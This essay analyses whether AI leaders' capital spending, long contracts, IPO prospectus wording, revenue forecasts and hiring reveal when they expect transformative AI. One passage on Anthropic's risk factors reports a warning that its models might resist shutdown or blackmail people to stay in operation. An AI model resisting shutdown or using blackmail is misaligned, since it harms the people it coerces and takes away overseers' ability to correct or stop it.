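Sarma and colleagues argue that in a race to AGI, a company might spend heavily without thinking that transformative AI is imminent, because it would be catastrophic if a competitor got there first. Its leader would still have to give early arrival some probability, but that probability could be quite small. Sarma and colleagues also note that the biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, so their words and spending are not independent evidence.

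Alphabet's recent behaviour is consistent with a race. The Business Times reports that investors in the sector worry about both overspending and falling behind. On the day it published its third-quarter results, Google announced a new model, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the company was again "leading at the frontier".

### Cheap capital and ordinary customers

Large technology companies might also invest in AI because they have more cash than good uses for it. This could explain some of the spending, but probably not most of it. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, each dollar of AI capital must bring in 40 cents a year, 25 cents to replace worn-out equipment and 15 cents for investors. If investors required only 10 cents, companies would want about 22 per cent more capital. Even if investors required nothing, companies would want only about twice as much, well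 short of 2.7 times.

The companies are also investing nearly all the cash their operations generate. The four largest spenders invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and received $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish news report. In the same period of 2025, they invested $257.4 billion and received $401.7 billion. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in that period, but have since stopped.

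Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was minus $9.07 billion in the third quarter. Its shares fell by more than 10 per cent after it announced this, but it still plans to increase capital expenditure significantly in 2027. This suggests conviction, since its leaders are accepting immediate losses and angry shareholders.

Much of that conviction may concern ordinary customers. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). In his own explanation, Pichai pointed to Google's existing products, saying its AI investments were "driving overall Search query growth, including commercial queries". A leader could say that and spend accordingly without any view about AGI.

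Companies' official explanations are often even more mundane. In April, Meta raised its 2026 spending forecast by $10 billion, attributing the increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to capacity for future years. Amazon's $200 billion forecast in February covered robotics and satellites as well as AI.

Cloud companies' orders also partly reflect their customers' beliefs. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate for Amazon partly on its agreements to supply Anthropic and OpenAI. If Amazon builds a data centre because Anthropic has promised to rent it, Amazon's leaders need to believe only that Anthropic will pay. Counting both companies' commitments as evidence of short timelines would count Anthropic's belief twice.

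### Paying for the chance of an early arrival

A leader may also build extra capacity in case AI improves sooner than he expects. In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies that see a 50 per cent chance of another boom next year want 78 per cent more capital than companies that see no chance of one. With a 10 per cent chance, they want only about 14 per cent more, because the extra capital will probably earn too little.

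A small chance of a boom has a much greater effect on investment if the possible boom is much larger. In the same model, the 2.7-fold increase in capital would make sense both for leaders who were sure of a 2.7-fold boom and expected nothing more, and for leaders who thought nothing had changed so far but saw a 15 per cent chance of a twentyfold boom next year. The second group would own this much equipment even though they thought transformative AI would probably not arrive next year.

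To tell these leaders apart, an observer would need to know what they would do with the equipment if no further boom came. A leader confident of ordinary demand will have customers ready, while one buying insurance will plan to use the spare capacity for less valuable work.

### How long the equipment lasts

Chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, according to a calculation by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, cited by Wachter and Wachter. He puts the equipment at about $28 billion per gigawatt, and the building and power connections at about $13 billion. The equipment may be obsolete within five or six years, while the building can last for decades.

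So the companies have to earn back most of the money by the early 2030s. If all of the four companies' 2026 spending went on AI capital, and that capital had to bring in 40 cents per dollar each year, they would need to earn almost $300 billion more a year after running costs. Microsoft's AI business, by comparison, had revenue of about $37 billion a year in early 2026. A leader who thought AI would not earn much until 2040 could not justify such purchases. This is the clearest evidence the spending gives about timing, but it concerns revenue, which could grow this much without AGI.

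Accounting rules also require companies to state how long they expect their equipment to last. Microsoft and Alphabet raised their estimates for servers from four years to six around 2023, and Meta has gradually raised its estimate from four years to five and a half. Amazon raised its estimate from three years to six, but in 2025 it cut the figure for some equipment back to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI.

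Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers will stay useful, as one would expect from a company that thinks AI is improving quickly, since better chips make old ones obsolete. But if transformative AI arrived, compute might become so valuable that companies would keep even their old chips running, so a long estimate is compatible with either short or long timelines. Companies also have a financial reason to choose a long estimate, because it spreads the cost of servers over more years and raises reported profits. Alphabet's longer estimate reduced its reported costs by $3.9 billion in 2023.

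### Long contracts and loans

Some commitments last much longer than the chips. In January 2026 Alphabet signed a $9.9 billion contract for electricity from 2027 to 2047. By March, it had also agreed to $75.6 billion of future lease payments, mainly for data centres, on terms of up to 25 years. Microsoft's equivalent commitments more than doubled in nine months, to $196.6 billion.

Leaders with very different timelines could sign the same 20-year power contract, because data centres will need electricity whether or not AI transforms the economy. Such a contract is therefore weak evidence that a leader expects the next 20 years to be fairly normal. The cost is also small for Alphabet, at about $500 million a year, compared with the roughly $200 billion it plans to invest in 2026.

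Very long bonds are also ambiguous evidence of what a leader believes. A leader who expects slow, steady growth might sell a 40-year bond to pay for a building with the same lifespan. One who expects transformative AI might sell the same bond because the debt will be trivial if the company becomes very rich, and because a fixed rate protects the company if rapid growth pushes up interest rates. Meta raised $29.9 billion from fixed-rate notes in November 2025, but companies with no view on AI routinely borrow at fixed rates.

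The choice between borrowing and selling shares is more informative. Malmendier and Tate's overconfident executives disliked selling shares because they thought investors undervalued their companies. A leader who expected transformative AI to multiply his company's value should be reluctant too. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt in the third quarter, but it also raised $12.4 billion by selling new shares, according to Asianet Newsable. This is slight evidence that its leaders do not think investors are badly underestimating its future. They may also have wanted to limit its debt, or thought that shareholders already expected a great deal from AI.

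### Paying more to get capacity sooner

The extra amount a leader will pay to get computing power sooner may be better evidence of their timeline than their total spending. A leader who thinks 2027 will be decisive should pay much more for capacity in 2027 than for the same capacity in 2028.

A premium paid for speed can be evidence of a leader's beliefs about transformative AI only if it exceeds what an ordinary business would pay. Suppose that opening a data centre a year early would bring $15 million of extra profit from customers who are already waiting. A sensible owner would pay up to $15 million for the earlier date, whatever she thought about transformative AI. If she paid $50 million, she would need some other reason, such as a belief that whoever had the most compute that year would develop transformative AI first.

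Alphabet is paying something like this premium. It builds its own data centres but also rents capacity from other cloud companies, and its chief financial officer warned in October that this would reduce profit margins in the near term. But Google Cloud's revenue has doubled in a year, so customer demand alone could explain why Alphabet did not want to wait.

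## What do leaders tell investors and contract partners?

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. The sale, the largest stock market debut on record, raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and business partners bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic raises $81B in record IPO, eclipsing SpaceX debut*. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

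To sell the shares, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus describing the business and its risks. Amodei risks little by giving a podcaster the wrong date for a "country of geniuses," but a misleading prospectus can cost his company billions, so the wording of the prospectus is a useful check on what he says elsewhere.

### The law on misleading investors

In the United States, the prospectus is part of a registration statement that the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement was wrong about something important or left out a fact readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show they checked the document with reasonable care. Buyers can recover their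 losses up to the total price of the offering, which in Anthropic's case could be as much as $81.3 billion.

The SEC does not vouch for these statements. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that it is a crime to claim that the SEC has approved the shares or the accuracy of the prospectus.

US law is more lenient about forecasts, but mostly for companies that are already listed. A 1995 law protects them from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they add meaningful warnings. This *safe harbour* excludes initial public offerings, so it does not cover what Anthropic wrote about the future in its prospectus. Courts can still dismiss a claim if the company put specific warnings next to its forecast. The Supreme Court also held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong, although a company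 can be liable if it hides facts that undermine the opinion.

Anthropic could therefore have written that it believed powerful AI would arrive by 2028, provided its leaders did believe this and had a reasonable basis for it. But if 2028 passed without powerful AI and the shares fell, investors' lawyers would search the company's emails for signs that its leaders had doubted the date. Few companies would take that risk to include a statement that no rule requires. If the prospectus contains no date, that is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders have no date in mind.

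### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

The same law encourages companies to list everything that might go wrong, because buyers will find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public.

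Some of Anthropic's warnings are unusual. It told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its models might resist being shut down or might blackmail people to stay in operation, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

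In a risk factor, a company states that something could happen, without saying how likely it is or when. A leader who gave human extinction a 1 per cent chance this century would have much the same reason to mention it as one who feared it by 2028. Anthropic also had little choice about including the warning, since Amodei has warned of catastrophe for years and leaving it out would have looked like concealment. Suppose that, in Anthropic's position, 95 per cent of leaders with short timelines and 80 per cent of other leaders would include such a warning. Its inclusion should then raise an observer's confidence that Amodei believes his timeline from, say, 40 per cent to 44 per cent.

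The blogger thezvi, who published a close reading of the filing, complains that Anthropic said too little about the danger. He thinks it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. This counts somewhat against the theory that talk of catastrophe is marketing, since one would expect Anthropic to emphasise such warnings in its prospectus if they helped to sell shares. However, lawyers may have toned them down, and investors had already heard more dramatic warnings from Amodei.

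### What Anthropic wrote about timing

Published accounts of Anthropic's prospectus quote no year for powerful AI. Anthropic told the public in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and it filed the prospectus at the start of that period.

Anthropic told investors that it expects AI to rapidly transform every sector of the world economy, according to *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. This is close to a forecast of transformative AI, and Anthropic presented it as an expectation rather than a risk. But "rapidly" could mean three years or fifteen.

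The plan to have AI build AI is more informative. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using its models to develop their own successors, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A leader who thought this was 20 years away would hardly tell investors that the business depends on it, so the plan is evidence against leaders holding very long timelines. It is weak evidence of whether they expect two years or seven, because AI can take over the work gradually and help the company at every stage.

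A week after the first filing, Anthropic added its clearest statement about timing in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. The amendment discusses the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what protection its models need as they become more capable. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic wrote that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicate that "we may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

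I think this is better evidence than anything in the original 93 pages. It refers to estimates that Anthropic already has, and a court could order the company to produce them. US courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something may happen when it already has. A company with such estimates would have good reason to disclose them before selling shares. Inventing them would bring a company little benefit and expose it to legal risk.

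The sentence is still a much narrower claim than a date for powerful AI. Faster AI research is one step towards a country of geniuses, and nobody knows how many months or years separate the two. Anthropic also wrote that it had not found that any current model had crossed the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, reports that the company does not yet expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight.

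Amodei writes of "almost unimaginable power" in his essays, which are bolder than Anthropic's prospectus but do not contradict it. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the prospectus covers the same benefits and dangers, including a cure for cancer, new biological weapons and AI that people can no longer "understand and control". The main difference is that the prospectus leaves out Amodei's dates.

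### Six totals for one company's commitments

Anthropic's promises to pay for computing power are harder to dismiss than its wording. Reports put the total between $450 billion and $900 billion, mostly because they count different things. The lowest figure is from *The Wall Street Journal*, which thezvi quotes, and the next lowest is from Reuters. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* adds up the named contracts. The two highest totals are Anthropic's own, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the higher one.

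| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements in a draft of the prospectus, payable over seven to ten years | thezvi |
| At least $518 billion | Computing infrastructure over ten years; Anthropic must pay for about 80% of it whether or not it uses it | 24 Chasa |
| About $637 billion | Contracts with seven named suppliers in the October filing | Kahawatungu |
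| Roughly $800 billion | One reader's estimate of all compute commitments, made when the official total was still blank | thezvi |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after 30 September | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the amendment of 10 November | Observer |

Even the largest total excludes the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements that fix no dollar amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Its formal table of contractual obligations, however, comes to only $320 billion.

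The due dates of Anthropic's payments matter more than the total. The company owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. It owes more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. That is roughly $120 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, then about $30 billion a year for the next 15 years.

Anthropic can nearly afford this compute already. Its *run rate*, the yearly revenue it would have if recent sales continued, was $81 billion at the end of October. If that doubled once and then stopped growing, it would be $162 billion a year, more than the yearly bill for compute at its highest. That revenue would also have to cover Anthropic's other costs, but the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its leaders could have signed these contracts while expecting only a very successful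 software business.

Amodei told Patel that a company counting on tenfold growth would place orders worth $1 trillion a year. Anthropic has committed to about an eighth of that. Amodei could have made this choice whether he privately expected powerful AI soon or in the 2030s.

### What the individual contracts show

Anthropic has firmly committed to buying much less from Amazon than the "up to five gigawatts" that Amazon disclosed in April. It agreed to spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That averages $11 billion a year, enough for about one gigawatt at Amodei's prices. Anthropic can buy more if it needs to, but it has not risked the company by committing to more now.

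Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, are shorter and have higher monthly payments. Anthropic will pay up to $120.5 billion on terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. A leader who expected the next three years to be decisive would want contracts like these, but so would one whose customers were already waiting for capacity.

The contracts may reveal more about Musk. If he thought whoever had the most compute before 2029 would build transformative AI first, he should be very reluctant to rent $37 billion of it a year to a competitor. He may need the money, or he may have more chips than his own researchers can use well. Still, I count this as modest evidence that he does not see the next three years as a race that compute alone will decide. Google also competes with Anthropic and has sold it $121.3 billion of cloud computing,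 but renting out computers was already a large part of Google's business.

Anthropic also paid extra to get compute quickly. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. Together with $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, this turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. If Anthropic had foreseen the demand, it could have ordered more capacity earlier at a lower price, so the expense suggests that Amodei had been as cautious about compute as he told Patel. It does not show that he was paying to reach powerful AI sooner, because Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent in the same quarter and the company needed compute to serve its customers.

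According to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, Anthropic warned that several suppliers rely on outside funding to buy chips and build data centres. If that funding runs out, the company said, its contracted capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

### Are the revenue forecasts too low for transformative AI?

Companies also give investors revenue forecasts when they raise money privately, and journalists often obtain them. Misleading investors in these forecasts carries some legal risk too. US law forbids fraud in private share sales, although an investor usually has to prove that the company deceived them deliberately or recklessly.

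Sceptics argue that the revenue forecasts look too low for companies that expect to transform the economy, because a system that could do most intellectual work should earn far more. In September 2024, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $100 billion in 2029. That same month, Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. In November 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic expected revenue of up to $70 billion in 2028.

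This objection is weaker for Anthropic than it first seems. A forecast of $70 billion for one company fits Amodei's slow case well, because the whole industry earns only low hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028 in that case. It does not fit his central view, in which the geniuses could arrive in 2027, unless he also expects customers to adopt them slowly. Anthropic apparently showed investors figures that it could still meet if he was wrong about the date.

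Defenders of the leaders reply that companies deliberately forecast less than they expect. Investors may not believe a forecast of trillions, and they punish companies that fall short of their forecasts. After Anthropic disclosed some of its finances at an investor event in October, some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

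The companies have beaten several of their forecasts, some by a wide margin. Reuters reported in December 2022 that OpenAI expected $1 billion of revenue in 2024. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) gives Anthropic's forecast for 2026.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022: $1 billion of revenue in 2024 | About $3.7 billion |
| OpenAI, 2024: $11.6 billion of revenue in 2025 | About $13 billion |
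| Anthropic, 2025: a run rate of around $26 billion in 2026 | $81 billion by the end of October |
| Anthropic, 2025: up to $70 billion of revenue in 2028 | Run rate already above this in October 2026 |

I doubt that deliberate caution fully explains the low forecasts. If Anthropic's leaders had privately expected a run rate of $80 billion when they forecast $26 billion to investors, they would probably have reserved more compute in advance and avoided paying so much for it in the third quarter. They seem to have been surprised. If so, the forecasts partly reflect what they expected to earn, and their expectations in 2025 were more modest than their speeches suggested, at least for revenue.

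Actual growth, by contrast, has been close to the tenfold rise Amodei described to Patel, which would bring Anthropic to $100 billion a year at the end of 2026. Its run rate rose by $10 billion in October, and two more months like that would bring it to $101 billion. But a run rate differs from a year's revenue. Anthropic calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month's subscriptions by 12, so one good month can raise it a lot.

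Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that "we do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates", as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. This warning is compatible with Amodei's public forecast of trillions of dollars for the industry before 2030. Anthropic's revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, and it would need to grow only about 2.2-fold a year to get from $81 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2029.

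Observers expect OpenAI to list its shares as early as 2027, but it has not yet published a prospectus. Until it does, outsiders depend on leaked figures, which may come from someone who wants the company to look good.

### A contract that put a price on AGI

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract in which the arrival of AGI would change who got paid. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use all of its technology except AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

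This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. In 2023 the two companies reportedly also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. The Information, which reported the test in December 2024, described that figure as the total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled. The threshold is therefore tied to investors' returns, including Microsoft's, and has little to do with intelligence.

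This test is easy to misread as a forecast. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect to make a profit until about 2029, so its own projections made the financial version of AGI unlikely before the 2030s. Altman could have agreed to the test while expecting human-level AI in 2027, because profits come only after the technology has spread. Microsoft's insistence on a number shows mainly that it did not want OpenAI's board to decide alone whether AGI had been reached.

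In October 2025 the companies revised the terms:

- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, now including models built after AGI.
- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
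- OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

The right to use post-AGI models until 2032 is worth something only if AGI arrives before then. If Microsoft's leaders had been certain it would not, they would have had no reason to give up anything for that right. But they may have wanted it even if they thought the chance was quite low, because losing access to OpenAI's best models would have been a disaster for Microsoft's products. They may also have feared a premature declaration of AGI more than AGI itself. Nadella said in early 2025 that a company's own claim to have reached AGI would be meaningless, and a panel of experts is a sensible protection against such a claim, whatever one thinks about timelines.

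In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again, so that the payments largely no longer depended on AGI. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a capped total, regardless of how far its technology has progressed. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through other cloud companies.

A fixed end date looks like a bet about AGI. Suppose OpenAI pays Microsoft 10 a year from 2026, and that under the October terms only a verified declaration of AGI could end the payments. The numbers are invented and leave out the upper limit on the payments.

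| Panel verifies AGI at the end of | Total under the October 2025 terms | Total under the April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30 | 50 |
| 2030 | 50 | 50 |
| 2035 | 100 | 50 |

OpenAI loses from the change if AGI arrives before the end of 2030 and gains if it arrives later. Someone who looked only at this term would conclude that Altman expects AGI after 2030 and Nadella expects it sooner, which is roughly the opposite of what they have said in public.

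I don't think this conclusion is safe. OpenAI got other things in return, above all the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors, which could easily be worth more than two years of payments. It was also preparing to sell shares, and a large bill that depends on a panel's opinion about AGI is hard to explain to investors. Even a leader who was sure OpenAI would have AGI in 2028 might doubt that a panel would agree quickly, given how much people argue about the definition. But OpenAI gave up a payoff that depended on early AGI, and this is at least slight evidence that it wasn't confident a panel would soon verify AGI.

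### Emails from OpenAI's early years

Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. The case made many of the founders' emails public, some of which OpenAI published itself. Most of the emails are about money and control, but a few mention dates.

A plan that circulated among the founders in 2017 predicted that robotics would be completely solved within three years. It also predicted that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment could use so much compute that, with the right algorithm, there would be a real chance of waking up to AGI. The plan estimated that finding the algorithm might take another two to four years, which implies AGI between about 2023 and 2025. In January 2018, Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that he and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were able to convince reputable people that AGI could happen within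 ten years.

These emails count against the claim that OpenAI's leaders invented short timelines after ChatGPT to raise money. They were discussing such dates five years earlier, in messages they did not expect the public to read. However, Musk was OpenAI's main donor, so the people writing to him had a reason to impress him, and Brockman was describing what he could persuade potential funders to believe. The emails also show how wrong the founders could be about the near future, since robotics was nowhere near solved in 2020.

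Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018. That December, he emailed its leaders that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. His urgency suggests he didn't think AGI was decades away, but it could also reflect his worry about losing to Google, and he gave no date.

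## What do hiring, pay and product choices reveal?

Most hiring and product choices are weaker evidence of what AI leaders believe than they seem. Anthropic and OpenAI are still recruiting engineers, although Amodei predicts that AI will soon do most of an engineer's job. Critics say this shows that leaders do not believe their own forecasts, and they make similar arguments about the products AI companies sell. But an employee or an advertisement can repay its cost within months, so a leader who expects the world to change in two years can still want both.

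### Predictions about software engineers

Amodei made his best-known prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos, on 20 January 2026 according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*. His own words were more hesitant than that headline. Rahul M's *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'* (2026) quotes him as beginning "I think… I don't know…" and saying that AI "might be six to twelve months away" from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish. Three days later, Fortune (2026) paraphrased him as saying that engineers were "six to 12 months from being obsolete". Some of the supposed conflict between his words and his hiring comes from paraphrases like this one.

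| When | Speaker | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Zuckerberg, to Rogan | AI that can work as a mid-level engineer at Meta and elsewhere | Probably 2025 |
| 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of lines of code | Three to six months |
| January 2026 | Amodei, at Davos | AI does "most, maybe all" of an engineer's work | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| February 2026 | Amodei, to Patel | AI does coding from start to finish | One or two years |
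| February 2026 | Amodei, to Patel | Demand for software engineers falls by 90% | None given |

In February, Amodei gave a later deadline for coding than he had at Davos a few weeks earlier. The Davos window closes in January 2027, and there is no agreed test for whether AI does most of an engineer's work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports two partial measures from the company's prospectus. Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

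Neither number measures how much useful work gets done. If both used the same units, engineers would themselves be writing about four and a half times as much code as in 2024 (a tenth of 45 times the old amount), which is hard to believe. Patel objected to such measures in February, pointing out that compilers, the programs that turn an engineer's code into machine instructions, already write "all the lines of software". Amodei agreed that lines of code were a weak criterion. He estimated at the time that coding models made the company's work as a whole 15 to 20 per cent faster, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier.

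### How fast the companies are hiring

Anthropic had about 300 employees in late 2023 (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*), about 950 in November 2024 (Contrary Research) and about 5,300 by 30 September 2026 (the prospectus, via thezvi). From November 2024, its staff grew more than fivefold in under two years, while Claude took over writing most of the company's code.

OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023. In March 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that the new staff would work mostly in product development, engineering, research and sales, and that the company had expanded its San Francisco offices to more than a million square feet. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026) counted 749 open positions at the company on 21 August. Five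 of the ten longest-open positions were for software engineers, though a company may leave an advertisement up for years just to collect applications.

Many of the new jobs involve selling AI or helping customers use it. In September 2025 Anthropic said it would triple its staff outside the United States and expand its applied AI team fivefold (Business Standard, *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US*, 2025). In 2026 it planned a fivefold expansion of the team that works with partner companies (CRN, *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push*). OpenAI has recruited "technical ambassadors" to help businesses use its tools. Its senior hires of 2026 include the marketing chief of the software company ServiceNow and the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes (Haranas, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow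 In 2026*, 2026).

### When hiring makes sense despite automation

A company may need more engineers when AI does most of their work. If AI takes over 90 per cent of the work of a company's 100 software engineers, each can deliver ten times as much. The company then needs 200 engineers if it wants twenty times as much software, but only 50 if it wants five times as much. Economists call people and machines *complements* when having more of one makes the other more valuable, as in the first case.

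But if AI takes over all of the work, the company needs no engineers, however much software it wants. Going from most of the work to all of it therefore affects hiring far more than going from 80 to 90 per cent. Amodei told Patel he thought demand for software engineers would eventually fall by 90 per cent, so he can recruit engineers this year without contradicting himself.

Hiring someone can also pay off quickly. Suppose an engineer costs $1 million a year and takes three months to become useful, and AI takes over the whole job twelve months after the hire. The company gets nine months of useful work for its $1 million, so the hire makes sense if that work is worth at least $1.33 million a year. If AI takes over after only six months, and the company can stop paying at once, it gets three months of useful work for $500,000. That work must then be worth at least $2 million a year.

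Anthropic could plausibly meet either condition. Its revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was $6.6 million per employee, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. One additional engineer might bring in much less than this average. But a company growing this fast loses a lot of business when it is short of people, so its leader can justify hiring an engineer without knowing what that engineer will be doing in 2029.

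Ordinary recruitment commits a fast-growing technology company to very little, so it is fairly easy to reconcile with short timelines. Hiring would be harder to reconcile with them if companies were promising jobs they could not easily cut, or recruiting people who would need years of training, as in a large programme to turn school-leavers into senior engineers by 2032.

### Ten thousand engineers to install Claude

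On 2 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would spend $100 million to train 10,000 "Frontier Deployed Engineers" by the end of 2027. These engineers work inside a customer's business, connecting AI to its software and changing how its staff work. Someone who expects AI to be equivalent to a "country of geniuses" by then might wonder why businesses would still need so many people to help them adopt it.

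Customers and consulting firms nominate their own engineers for Anthropic's training, so the trainees will not be Anthropic employees. They first spend several days on a simulated installation and take a practical exam. Those who pass spend 12 weeks leading a real Claude project at their own employer, with help from Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Anthropic is investing $100 million to train AI engineers*. OpenAI mainly trains its own staff to do this work, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic earmarks $100 million to train over 10,000 AI engineers*.

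The programme is also cheap for Anthropic. It costs $10,000 per engineer and $100 million in total, which is about 13 hours of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion. Peterson (2026) presumes in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* that Anthropic hopes to recover some of the money when customers spend more on Claude. An engineer who led an employer to spend $20,000 more on Claude would probably cover the cost of their own training.

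The timing is the most awkward part for Amodei. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits $100 Million To Train 10,000 AI Engineers*, the first engineers will not finish until early 2027, when Anthropic once expected powerful AI to emerge. Most of the rest will qualify later that year. If Patel is right about diffusion, powerful AI should be able to do much of its own installation. Amodei can answer that large customers will still adopt it slowly. He gives the same reason for his caution about compute, so the programme is at least consistent with what he says elsewhere.

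Companies with less dramatic expectations are doing the same thing. Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft each announced multi-billion-dollar investments in similar engineers in 2026. At five large consulting firms, openings for such engineers rose to 1,404 in the year to May, while total job advertisements fell by about 24 per cent.

Suppose that 95 per cent of leaders with long timelines would start such a programme in Anthropic's position, compared with 85 per cent of leaders with short timelines, a few of whom would expect AI to install itself before the training proved useful. The likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.95, or about 0.9. An observer who gave a 40 per cent probability to Amodei believing his timeline should lower it to about 37 per cent.

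### Meta's pay offers

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to rebuild its AI research by offering a few people far more than technology companies had ever paid employees. Altman said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. As a competitor for the same people, he had reasons to make Meta look desperate, but reports of specific offers soon followed. According to *The New York Times*, Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years. He declined, then accepted when Meta raised the offer to about $250 million, of which he might receive as much as $100 million in the first year.

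The terms suggest that Meta wanted results by about 2029, and especially in the first year. But the contract's four-year length probably reflects custom more than a forecast, because technology companies commonly spread an employee's shares over four years. A better way to estimate the payoff period is to ask how much Deitke would have to contribute to justify the cost. The last column compares that contribution with the roughly $140 billion that Meta plans to invest in 2026.

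| How long his work benefits Meta | Benefit needed each year | As a share of Meta's 2026 investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $250 million | 0.18% |
| 2 years | $125 million | 0.09% |
| 4 years | $62.5 million | 0.04% |
| 10 years | $25 million | 0.02% |

Even if his work gave Meta an advantage for only a year, making that year's spending 0.2 per cent more effective would more than cover the package. A researcher who found a slightly better way to train a large model could do that. The package is therefore compatible with almost any payoff period, and a leader could justify it whether they expected superintelligence in 2027 or wanted better advertising software for the next decade.

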